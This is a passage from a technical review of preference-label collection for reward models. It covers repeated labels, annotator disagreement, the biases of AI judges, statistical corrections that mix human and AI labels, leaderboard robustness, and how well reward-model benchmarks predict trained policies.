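A developer with a fixed budget can label many pairs once or fewer pairs several times. For training data, new pairs are usually better. Suppose the developer spreads $N$ labels over $N/r$ pairs, with $r$ labels each. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance between pairs in whatever the developer is estimating, and $s^2$ the variance of single labels on the same pair. The variance of the overall average is

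$$\frac{\tau^2+s^2/r}{N/r}=\frac{r\tau^2+s^2}{N},$$

which is smallest at $r=1$. As with annotators, labels that share a pair overlap in what they reveal.

Majority voting wastes further information. If every pair in the summarisation data had a right answer and all disagreement came from independent mistakes, a single label would be wrong 17% of the time and the majority of three would be wrong about 7.5% of the time. By the flip formula, one majority label then has as much information as about 1.6 single labels, but it takes three labels to produce. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could label as many comparisons as possible.

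The calculation changes if new pairs are expensive, for example because an expert has to write each prompt. If a new pair costs as much as $c$ labels, the best number of labels per pair is $\sqrt{c\,s^2/\tau^2}$, which is two when $c=4$ and the variances are equal. Repeated labels are also necessary in test sets, which are meant to give the right answer for particular pairs, and in any study of disagreement.

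HelpSteer3-Preference is the main example in favor of collecting several labels per pair. Reward models trained on its filtered labels reached 82.4% on the RM-Bench benchmark, about 10 points above the best earlier result. But HelpSteer3-Preference also recruited specialists, such as software engineers for the coding tasks, and did not compare its data with the same number of labels spread over more pairs. The result therefore doesn't show that repeated labels were a better use of the budget than labeling more pairs.

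Developers who collect several labels per pair should keep them all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, once with majority labels and once with every individual label. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 58% for the model trained on all labels. Even the model trained on all labels was often too confident on pairs where annotators strongly disagreed.

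Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, propose a third option, keeping only the pairs in which one response is clearly preferred. An evenly split pair needs nearly 100 labels for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, which they consider too expensive to collect. Instead, they trained a first reward model on Anthropic's data and discarded the pairs whose two responses it scored similarly. Models trained on the remaining pairs did better, despite the smaller dataset.

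This seems to contradict the theory, in which close pairs carry the most information about the reward. The theory assumes that annotators pay equal attention to every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows in proportion to $1/(\beta^2\delta^2)$, where δ is the true reward gap and β is the annotators' attention. A pair can therefore look close because a large difference is hard to notice, and labels on such pairs contain little information. Discarding these labels removes noise, but it also removes the only data about differences that people tend to miss.

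Doubling annotators' attention would help as much as collecting four times as many labels. Researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, and 65–80% of the time otherwise. Some of that difference must come from people persuading one another, but it suggests that many disagreements were about details one of them had overlooked. For difficult pairs, paying annotators to spend longer could be a better use of money than collecting more pairs or more labels.

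### When people want different things

When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, labeling more carefully won't resolve the disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took 50 pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators had clearly disagreed, and assigned reasons for the disagreements. Different tastes in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Unclear prompts, formatting and whether to refuse a request were also common reasons. Factual errors or broken text in a response, which some annotators might have missed, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. With only 50 pairs from each dataset, these percentages could easily be off by 10 points, and the reasons are the researchers' interpretations rather than explanations from the annotators.

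Two groups of annotators can disagree because individual labels are noisy, even if the groups judge responses the same way. Jha compared the two experts with the two crowdworkers on the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, and found that the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Leaving ties aside, the rate would be about 9% even if every annotator had the same 82% chance of picking the better response. Showing a real difference between the groups takes more labels from each group on the same pairs.

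Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose between responses that expressed different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone grieving. In every country, some people leaned towards traditional values and others towards secular ones. Part of that spread is chance, because each person's score on a dimension rests on only about seven choices, and someone who picked at random among the three value-coded responses would often appear to lean one way. The researchers also found that when a model generated sets of four responses in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional response. Labels on the other 85% can't be used to estimate how many people would have preferred a traditional response.

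If 60% of people really do prefer the secular answer, collecting more labels will measure that share more precisely but won't remove the disagreement. Treating the other 40% as flipped labels and correcting for them would be a mistake, because the resulting reward model would predict a larger majority than actually exists. Community Alignment includes 2,582 sets of responses with at least ten annotators each. With ten labels, the estimate of an even split has a standard error of 16 points, so such data is more useful for finding patterns across many requests than for estimating the split on any one of them.

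## Studies of AI labels and of mixing them with human ones

A language model can also compare responses. A program gives it the prompt, two responses and an instruction such as "choose the more helpful response", then records its answer as a preference label. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, and call training on its labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

The main attraction of AI labels is their price. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, paid people $25 an hour for comparisons that took 12 minutes on average, or about $5 each, although each comparison covered five criteria and came with written reasons. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, put the cost of 40 comparisons by a strong AI judge at about 14 cents. At those prices, 100,000 AI labels cost about $350, while 1,000 human labels cost about $5,000.

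A developer can afford enough AI labels to make sampling error tiny, but any difference between the AI judge's preferences and people's remains as bias.

### Asking the same judge again

AI judges make some chance errors, which repeating the question removes. GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when Xu and colleagues asked it again with its randomness setting at 1.

Suppose, though, that 60% of people prefer A to B, but the judge picks B 60% of the time because B is longer. The majority of 101 verdicts then favours B 98% of the time, so asking the judge repeatedly makes the wrong label more likely.

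Swapping the order of the responses is more informative, because many judges favour the response in a particular position. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. On average, the judges gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. The rate was 87% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 31% for the small Qwen2.5-7B.

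*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) found that judges from four older families of open models reversed their choice on 55% of pairs when the order of the two responses was swapped. Randomness alone can't explain this, because a judge that picks A with probability $p$ in either order reverses with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. Averaging the two orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but it also turns every reversed pair into a tie and so loses whatever the judge could tell about that pair.

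### Length, family and shared mistakes

In the tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, judges chose the longer response in 65% of comparisons and people chose it in 60%. For overall quality, judges and people differed very little when the two lengths were within 25% of each other. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9 percentage points more often than people did. Longer responses also differ in content, so length may not be the whole cause.

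Judges also tend to favour responses from models in their own family. Mikhailov and colleagues found an excess preference of 5 to 11 points in nine of twelve pairings between a judge and a model from its own family. This bias is hard to measure because a judge may favour its family's responses simply because they are good. Awuni and colleagues found that the Qwen judge supported Qwen responses 16 points more than other families' responses, while the Yi judge showed no such difference, but Qwen's responses were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When they instead compared how much different judges supported the same family's responses, Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points, and the average over the four families was 6.7.

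Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. The judges assigned each word fragment in their own family's responses about twice the probability of fragments in other responses. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

In *PRIMEAPE*, a majority vote of the five best judges did slightly worse than the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The five agreed with one another more than with people (a kappa of 0.46 against 0.28), and on 9% of comparisons they all gave the same verdict and the human label contradicted it. Some of these disagreements may be the annotator's errors, since only one person labeled each pair, although a second person reviewed the label.

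Bias seems to shrink as judges improve. Xu and colleagues asked fifteen judges to compare sets of 30 answers to a factual question. In each set, exactly five answers were fully correct, and some contained empty elaboration. Ranking answers by GPT-4o-mini's verdicts put 56% of the correct ones in the top five. Rankings from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 put all of them there, but GPT-5.1 was tested on only three sets and Claude Opus 4.8 on only one.

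### Why AI labels can't reveal their own bias

A natural fix is to add a length term to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate the judge's bias along with the rewards. With $x_i$ for the length of response $i$ and $c$ for the bias, the log-odds that the judge prefers A to B are

$$r_A-r_B+c\,(x_A-x_B).$$

Xu and colleagues showed that comparisons can't determine how strongly a judge favors length, $c$, when every response has its own unknown reward. If $x_i$ is the length of response $i$, adding $\delta x_i$ to each reward and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves every log-odds unchanged, so the labels fit equally well whether long answers are better or the judge merely favors length. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the fit was exactly as good for every value of $c$, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Software will still return an estimate of $c$, but only because its starting assumptions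 determine one.

Those assumptions can make results worse. When Xu and colleagues applied the length correction to a set of summaries where people did prefer longer ones, the share of the best summaries correctly identified fell from 52% to 43%.

One remedy is to have the judge compare a short and a long version of the same content. Both versions have the same reward, which cancels in the comparison, so the verdicts measure $c$ directly. Another remedy is to collect some human labels, which can correct biases that nobody has thought to look for.

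### A thousand human labels and a hundred thousand AI labels

Suppose people prefer a new model's responses to an old one's 50% of the time, and a developer wants to estimate that rate. A judge picks the new model's response 55% of the time and disagrees with the human label on 20% of pairs.

A thousand human labels give an estimate with a standard error of 1.6 points. A hundred thousand AI labels reduce the standard error to 0.16 points, but their estimate is biased upward by 5 points. That bias is as large as the standard error from a hundred human labels, so for this purpose the entire AI dataset is about as accurate as a hundred human labels.

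The two kinds of label are more useful together. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method that uses the human labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtracts it. Let $s$ be 1 if a person prefers the new model's response and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde s$ be the judge's label. With $N$ pairs that only the judge labelled and $n$ that both labelled, the corrected estimate is

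$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j).$$

Its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)/N+\mathrm{Var}(s-\tilde s)/n$. The difference $s-\tilde s$ is zero on the 80% of pairs where the two labels agree, and its variance is about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the human label alone. The correction therefore makes 1,000 human labels as informative as 0.25/0.20 × 1,000, or 1,250, would be without it.

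*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) improved on this by mixing the corrected estimate with the plain average of the human labels. The best mixture here gives the corrected estimate a weight of 60%.

| Labels used | Bias | Standard error | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human | 0 | 1.6 points | 1,000 |
| 100,000 AI | 5 points | 0.16 points | 100 |
| Both, plain correction | 0 | 1.4 points | 1,250 |
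| Both, best weighting | 0 | 1.3 points | 1,560 |

The same approach works for quantiles and for the weights in a linear or logistic regression, so it also works for a linear reward model. It needs no assumptions about how the judge works, and the only drawback of a poor judge is that it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. If a developer tunes a judge on the same human labels, the judge will look more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small. Most versions also assume that earlier votes don't affect which pairs people label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) removes that restriction for rankings of models.

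Adding AI labels to human ones sometimes helps very little. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), AI judges' predictions explained at most 8.5% of the variance in workers' individual ratings in a study of AI at work. Even perfect use of such predictions would help only as much as collecting about 9% more human labels, and in practice the typical gain was zero.

### The twice-the-data limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any such correction can save. If ρ is the correlation between the human and AI labels, the value of the human labels can rise by a factor of at most

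$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

however many AI labels there are. In the example, ρ² is 0.36 and the limit is 1.57, so the 100,000 AI labels already provide nearly all the possible benefit.

They then proved that ρ² is at most one half, and the factor at most two, when the judge agrees with the true label at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its own task. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of tasks and the judge labels 90% of its attempts correctly. At best, the judge catches all the failures, which are 10% of attempts, and wrongly fails another 10%. Half of the failures it reports are then real, and the factor is 1.8.

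The theorem covers unbiased estimates of an average from yes-or-no labels on randomly chosen cases. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit rises to four, so larger savings are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat.

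The limit of two doesn't apply to the 50% example, because 80% agreement is higher than a 50% success rate. But human disagreement imposes a similar limit there. Even a perfect judge can't predict which person will label a pair. If two people agree on a fraction $a$ of pairs and the overall rate is 50%, the share of variance in single labels that any judge can explain is at most $2a-1$. The largest possible factor is therefore

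$$\frac{1}{2(1-a)}.$$

The limit is 1.8 at the 72% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues measured, and 1.35 at the 63% in Anthropic's early data. Having several people label each pair would relax the limit, but the extra labels also cost money.

### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied the correction to training a policy. Their method starts from DPO. For a pair of responses, let $u$ be the reward gap that the policy implies. The usual loss is $\ell(u,1)=-\log\sigma(u)$ if the label favours the first response and $\ell(u,0)=-\log\sigma(-u)$ if it favours the second. With $z$ for human labels and $\hat z$ for AI labels, the debiased loss is

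$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(u_i,\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\big[\ell(u_j,\hat z_j)-\ell(u_j,z_j)\big].$$

The first sum is ordinary DPO on the AI labels. The second estimates the error in the loss from using a judge's labels. The bracket is zero when the person and the judge agree. If the person chose the first response and the judge chose the second, the bracket equals $u_j$, so subtracting it pushes the policy towards the person's choice. This push doesn't weaken as $u_j$ grows. A policy flexible enough to treat each pair separately could therefore lower the loss without limit, so it is important not to train for too long.

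The weights $w_j$ matter when the human-labelled responses came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. Each weight is the probability of the two responses under the model that produced the AI-labelled data, divided by their probability under the model that produced the human-labelled data. If one response is three times as likely under the first model and the other twice as likely, the pair has a weight of six. Weighting removes the mismatch on average, but uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. If a tenth of 1,000 human-labelled pairs have a weight of 5.5 and the rest 0.5, the effective sample size is about 310. Weighting can't correct for responses that are missing from the human-labelled data, and the theory assumes there are none.

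Under this and other conditions, Xia and colleagues proved that the policy's loss in true reward is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac vN}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\,\|\hat w-w\|\right).$$

Here $v$ measures how flexible the family of policies is, ν is the rate at which judge and people disagree, and ϵ is a lower limit on the probabilities and weights. The last term is the error from estimating the weights. Because the bound leaves out constants, a disagreement rate of 20% does not necessarily cut the number of human labels needed to a fifth. In the earlier example, which had the same disagreement rate, the plain correction saved only a fifth of the human labels.

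The experiments used small language models. In most of them, Xia and colleagues took a dataset of preference labels, flipped 40% at random to imitate AI labels, and restored the true labels for a random fifth of the pairs. They compared debiased DPO with ordinary DPO on the same mixture and with DPO on all the true labels. In the last row of the table, a 1.7-billion-parameter model supplied the AI labels, and a 30-billion-parameter model supplied the labels that people would normally give. The table shows win rates, which are comparable only within a row.

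| Task | Ordinary DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all true labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Reddit summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weaker model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

With more random text generation, debiased DPO even slightly beat DPO on all the true labels in two settings, which is probably chance.

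These results are weaker evidence than they look. The method is meant to remove systematic bias, but random flips only add noise, and the correction closed less of the gap when a real model made the errors. The human-labelled pairs were also a random subset of all the pairs, so these tests didn't need the weights.

Xia and colleagues didn't compare their method with DPO trained on only the fifth of the labels that were true. When 40% of AI labels are flipped at random, ρ² is 0.04. For estimating a rate near 50%, the best weighting would then make 1,000 human labels as informative as at most 1,042, while the plain correction would make them only as informative as about 625. The improvement over mixed labels may therefore come mostly from relying on the true labels and largely ignoring the others.

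Xia and colleagues also developed a version that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. It estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the reference policy's. Its guarantee depends partly on the product of the errors in the judge and in the weights, so a small error in either one limits the effect of the other. On Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate from 66% to 72%, or to 78% with extra weight on the human labels. The win rate was 85% when all the labels were true. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators.

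### Dividing a budget

The variance formula also indicates how to divide money between people and a judge. If a human label costs $c_h$ and an AI label $c_a$, the best number of AI labels per human label is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c_h}{c_a}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

With the prices above and ρ² = 0.36, the best ratio is about 29 AI labels per human label. A developer with 1,000 human labels should buy about 29,000 AI labels for $100, which makes the human labels as useful as 1,540 would be on their own. Buying 100,000 AI labels raises this only to 1,560. At the best ratio, human labels account for 98% of the spending.

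When human labels are very scarce, assumptions about the judge can help. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, describe a judge by two error rates. In the 50% example, the judge picks the new model on 85% of the pairs where the person did, and on 25% of the pairs where the person didn't. If θ is the true preference rate, the judge's overall rate is

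$$0.25+(0.85-0.25)\,\theta,$$

and setting this to 0.55 gives θ = 0.5. But with only 40 human labels, the estimate of the 25% has a standard error of about 10 points. If it came out at 35%, the answer would be 40% instead of 50%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues estimate how often a model fails (θ) together with both of the judge's error rates, using all the labels and keeping each error rate within a range that the human labels make plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they treated the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately. The gains were largest with few human labels. They didn't use the method to train policies.

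*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a task where two AI models each propose a score, such as how polite an email is. A person can either supply the true score or, more cheaply, say which proposal is closer to it. The paper gives a method for choosing whether to buy the true score, the comparison or neither for each item, to make the final estimate as precise as possible within the budget.

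They proved that some true scores are essential. If the models propose 6 and 7 and a person says that 7 is closer, the true score could be 7 or 10, and more comparisons between the same proposals wouldn't show which. Comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price.

Developers also have to divide a labelling budget between the people whose preferences the model should learn. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a small model predict each person's choices and used three larger models to estimate where it was wrong. If the small model gives a 90% chance that a person prefers response A and the larger ones average 40%, the small model's expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9², or 0.49. If all four models give 90%, it is 0.09. The method buys true labels where this error is large, with extra weight for people whose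 preferences the AI labels represent badly and for any group the developer wants to prioritise.

With true labels for 20% of comparisons, it closed 75–86% of the average gap between policies trained only on AI labels and policies trained only on true ones. However, the study used synthetic personas instead of people, and it measured the gap by how well the policies predicted the personas' preferences, not by how much anyone liked the responses.

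### Tests in which AI labels matched human ones

Despite these biases, AI labels have done as well as human ones in several tests. Dorner and colleagues cite 85% agreement between judge models and experts on MT-Bench, a chatbot test. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did. The strongest judges that Xu and colleagues tested always picked the correct answers.

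However, the agreement rate counts mistakes but ignores their direction. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge with 85% agreement can be biased by up to 15 points either way. If the bias differs between two models, the judge is certain to rank them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. Even a judge that guesses at random can have high agreement. If a model wins 90% of its comparisons, a judge that randomly declares it the winner 90% of the time will agree with people 82% of the time.

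A single judge also repeats its errors across the whole dataset, whereas different people's errors partly cancel out. The test by Xu and colleagues avoids this problem because its correct answers are known, but it measures factual accuracy, which is only part of what people want from a response.

The training experiments have a similar weakness, because AI models usually scored the final policies. In the summary and dialogue tests by Xia and colleagues, language models determined all the win rates. If a policy learns to write longer answers and the evaluator favors longer answers, the added length will count as an improvement.

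Human labels on a random sample can detect such a bias. In the 50% example, 1,000 labels would measure the judge's 5-point bias with a standard error of 1.4 points. That measurement applies only to responses like those in the sample, so a developer would have to repeat it once training had changed the kind of responses the policy produces.

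## Evidence from public leaderboards and reward-model benchmarks

Most preference datasets are too sparse to check how well the Bradley–Terry model estimates any single reward. Public leaderboards allow a better check because they fit Bradley–Terry to votes on whole language models, each of which may have thousands of votes.

The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on some 50 models, with roughly 8,000 votes per model. The average person cast fewer than three votes, so individual tastes distort the results much less than in a dataset from 40 contractors.

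Outsiders can also re-analyse the data, because LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, has published 140,000 votes and its ranking code. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) used Arena votes to argue that users' standards rise over time. If higher standards lower users' opinion of both answers equally, they don't affect which answer users prefer.

### How Arena computes scores and intervals

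Each language model has a single Bradley–Terry score, and a tie counts as half a win for each model. The site shows closely matched pairs more often, so Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's loss by the probability of showing that pair. Without this weighting, the scores would depend on how often the site showed each pair if the Bradley–Terry model were wrong.

There are two common ways to compute the confidence intervals. The bootstrap draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, with replacement, refits the scores, and repeats this many times to see how much they vary. The sandwich estimator gets the covariance of the scores from a formula,

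$$\frac1n\,\hat H^{-1}\hat V\hat H^{-1},$$

where $\hat H$ is the average curvature of the loss and $\hat V$ is the variance of the individual votes' contributions to its slope. Unlike the Fisher-information intervals described earlier, this one has the right width in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Chiang and colleagues chose it because it gave smaller intervals in large samples.

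Suppose 50 evenly matched models have 8,000 votes each, spread evenly over their opponents. The gap between any two scores has a standard error of about 0.032 and a 95% margin of 0.062, or about 1.5 percentage points of win rate. The leaderboard therefore can't reliably separate two models if the better one beats the other less than about 51.5% of the time.

Arena therefore reports a rank spread as well as a rank. The spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. If three models have intervals of 0.1–0.3, 0.2–0.4 and 0.5–0.7, the model with the highest interval is clearly first, and each of the other two could be second or third.

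### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. Trying every set is impossible, so they estimated the influence of each vote separately. Let $x_i$ have a 1 for the first model in vote $i$, a −1 for the second and 0 for all others. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the first model won, and $p_i$ its predicted chance of winning. For an unweighted fit without ties, dropping vote $i$ changes the scores by approximately

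$$-\Big(\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,x_kx_k^\top\Big)^{-1}x_i\,(y_i-p_i).$$

The last factor measures how surprising the result was. If a model had a 95% chance of winning, dropping a loss moves its score 19 times as far as dropping a win.

The method ranks votes by their effect on the score gap between two models, drops the most influential ones and refits the scores. Refitting confirms every reported change in the ranking, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change it.

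Dropping two of the 57,477 votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one. In one, the user asked how to make Python classes installable with pip, and the winning answer broke off mid-word. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested in MIT News' *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* that such voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention.

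| Data | Judge | Votes or games | Dropped to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Public | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
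| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The comparison doesn't establish why MT-bench is more robust. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the reason is its expert annotators, mostly graduate students, and its 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench ranks only six models, which may be further apart in quality, and its ranking was also fairly robust when an AI judge supplied the labels.

### Why this is different from sampling error

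A confidence interval describes how much a score would vary across random samples of votes. The vote-dropping test measures how far the score can move when someone deliberately removes the most influential votes, so a statistically significant lead can still fail it.

If removing a tiny percentage of votes would reverse a lead, that doesn't prove the lead was due to chance. Suppose A beats B by 5,100 votes to 4,900. A's share is 51%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, so the lead is just significant at the 95% level. Removing 201 of A's votes, or 2% of the total, would reverse it. With a million votes, an equally significant lead would be 501,000 to 499,000, and removing 0.2% of the votes would reverse it. A lead of two standard errors is about $2\sqrt n$ votes, where $n$ is the total number of votes, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as $n$ grows.

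However, the top two models on Chatbot Arena seem to have been practically tied. Huang, Shen and colleagues also deleted a random 1% of the votes 100 times, and the same model stayed first in 77 of the trials. Deleting 1% at random typically shifts an estimate by only a tenth of its standard error, so the gap between the top two must be about 7% of its standard error for the leader to change in 23% of trials. A fresh sample of the same size would then put them in the same order only about 52% of the time. On every other leaderboard in the study, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials.

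One objection to the study is that closely matched leaders should be expected to swap places, and its own results support this. Changing the leader took 38 deletions after the team removed all votes involving the second-placed model, and 63 after it removed those involving the second to fifth. The 63 is not far below the 92 for MT-bench, although it is a much smaller percentage. Professional basketball games aren't decided by votes, but first place there was also fragile, probably because the best teams are close in strength.

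This reply explains the fragility but doesn't make first place more informative. People use leaderboards to choose models for their own tasks, which aren't a random sample of what Arena's visitors ask. Small departures from random sampling matter more when a conclusion depends on very few data points, according to the abstract of an ICML keynote on the study.

Reporting ranks based on confidence intervals helps, but a few votes can still change those ranks. Dropping 29 Chatbot Arena votes changed which models shared first place. In Search Arena, dropping 25 votes changed which models shared first place, while changing the single leader took 61. A rule based on whether intervals overlap has a sharp cutoff, and some models will be close to it.

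When the gaps are wider, the top of a ranking can be much more stable. *DashArena* (2026), which ranks eight models on building data dashboards, found the same top three in all 300 random samples of 100 tasks, while models in the middle changed places. However, each sample contained five-sixths of the 120 tasks, so the samples were bound to be similar.

Choosing which scores to publish can also bias a leaderboard. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), some companies privately tested several versions of a model and published only the best. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the claimed effect was overstated and that resubmitting the same model gives scores within a reasonable confidence interval. Both sides could be right, because the highest score among ten equally good versions will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, even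 if nearly every score is within its interval. The same bias arises when best-of-n sampling picks a response that the reward model overrates. New votes on the published version would gradually reduce the leaderboard's bias.

### How precisely a benchmark measures accuracy

Reward-model leaderboards use benchmarks of prompts with responses already marked as better or worse. A reward model's score is its accuracy, the share of prompts on which it ranks the better response first. If the measured accuracy is $a$ on $n$ independent prompts, its standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. An accuracy of 70% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 66% to 74%.

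Comparing two reward models takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 72% at the usual 95% confidence level, a team needs

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70\times0.30+0.72\times0.28)}{0.02^2}\approx 8{,}000$$

pairs for each model if the test sets are separate. Testing both models on the same pairs is much more efficient because pairs that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. If only the better model is right on 6% of pairs and only the worse one on 4%, about 2,000 pairs are enough.

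*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most prompts have one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25% on those. The table shows the results for the paper's highest-scoring reward model, with margins from the formula above.

| Domain | Prompts | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6% | ±3.2 points |
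| Precise instructions | 160 | 66.3% | ±7.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6% | ±6.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7% | ±1.7 |
| Staying on topic | 495 | 98.4% | ±1.1 |
| Several valid answers | 102 | 81.2% | ±7.6 (approximate) |
| Average | 1,865 | 84.1% | ±2.1 |

The average gives each domain equal weight, so the two smallest domains, with 14% of the prompts, contribute about two thirds of its variance. The models in third, fourth and fifth place scored 80.5%, 80.0% and 79.5%, too close to rank with confidence from these averages alone. Results for each prompt would allow a more precise comparison. The margins of error leave out the variation between training seeds.

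On benchmarks that use individual human preferences, disagreement between annotators also limits how accurate a reward model can be. *RewardBench 2* mostly avoids this limit by using responses that are correct or incorrect by a stated standard.

### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

A precise accuracy score is useful to a developer only if it helps predict how good the trained policy will be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse policies after RLHF.

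Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness better for some uses of the reward than for others. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests. The correlation between a reward model's *RewardBench 2* score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Performance on this task is fairly easy for a benchmark to predict, since both measurements involve picking from a small set of responses that ordinary language models wrote.

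Malik and colleagues also trained policies against 17 reward models with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a comparable model trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO model. But when a reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or was trained on a different kind of prompt, the policy did much worse, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. They advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe rather than use the model itself.

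Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained each of four small language models with 13 different reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so each result alone is weak evidence, but the team saw similar trends with other prompts and with a different reward model as the true reward.

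Their theory helps explain why accuracy predicts so little. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. A bad response that scores below that average usually does no harm, even if the reward model ranks it above a better one.

Some reward model errors can help training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at first, training concentrates on it and can stall there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave it −1 would lead the policy to the best response sooner. Shang and colleagues therefore proposed an accuracy measure that ignores ranking mistakes when all the worse responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were still below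 0.4.

They also prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses have little effect, but the proof requires these responses to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier example in which 1% of responses ruined best-of-n, and it gives little reassurance about heavy optimisation.

Other recent studies also report modest correlations:

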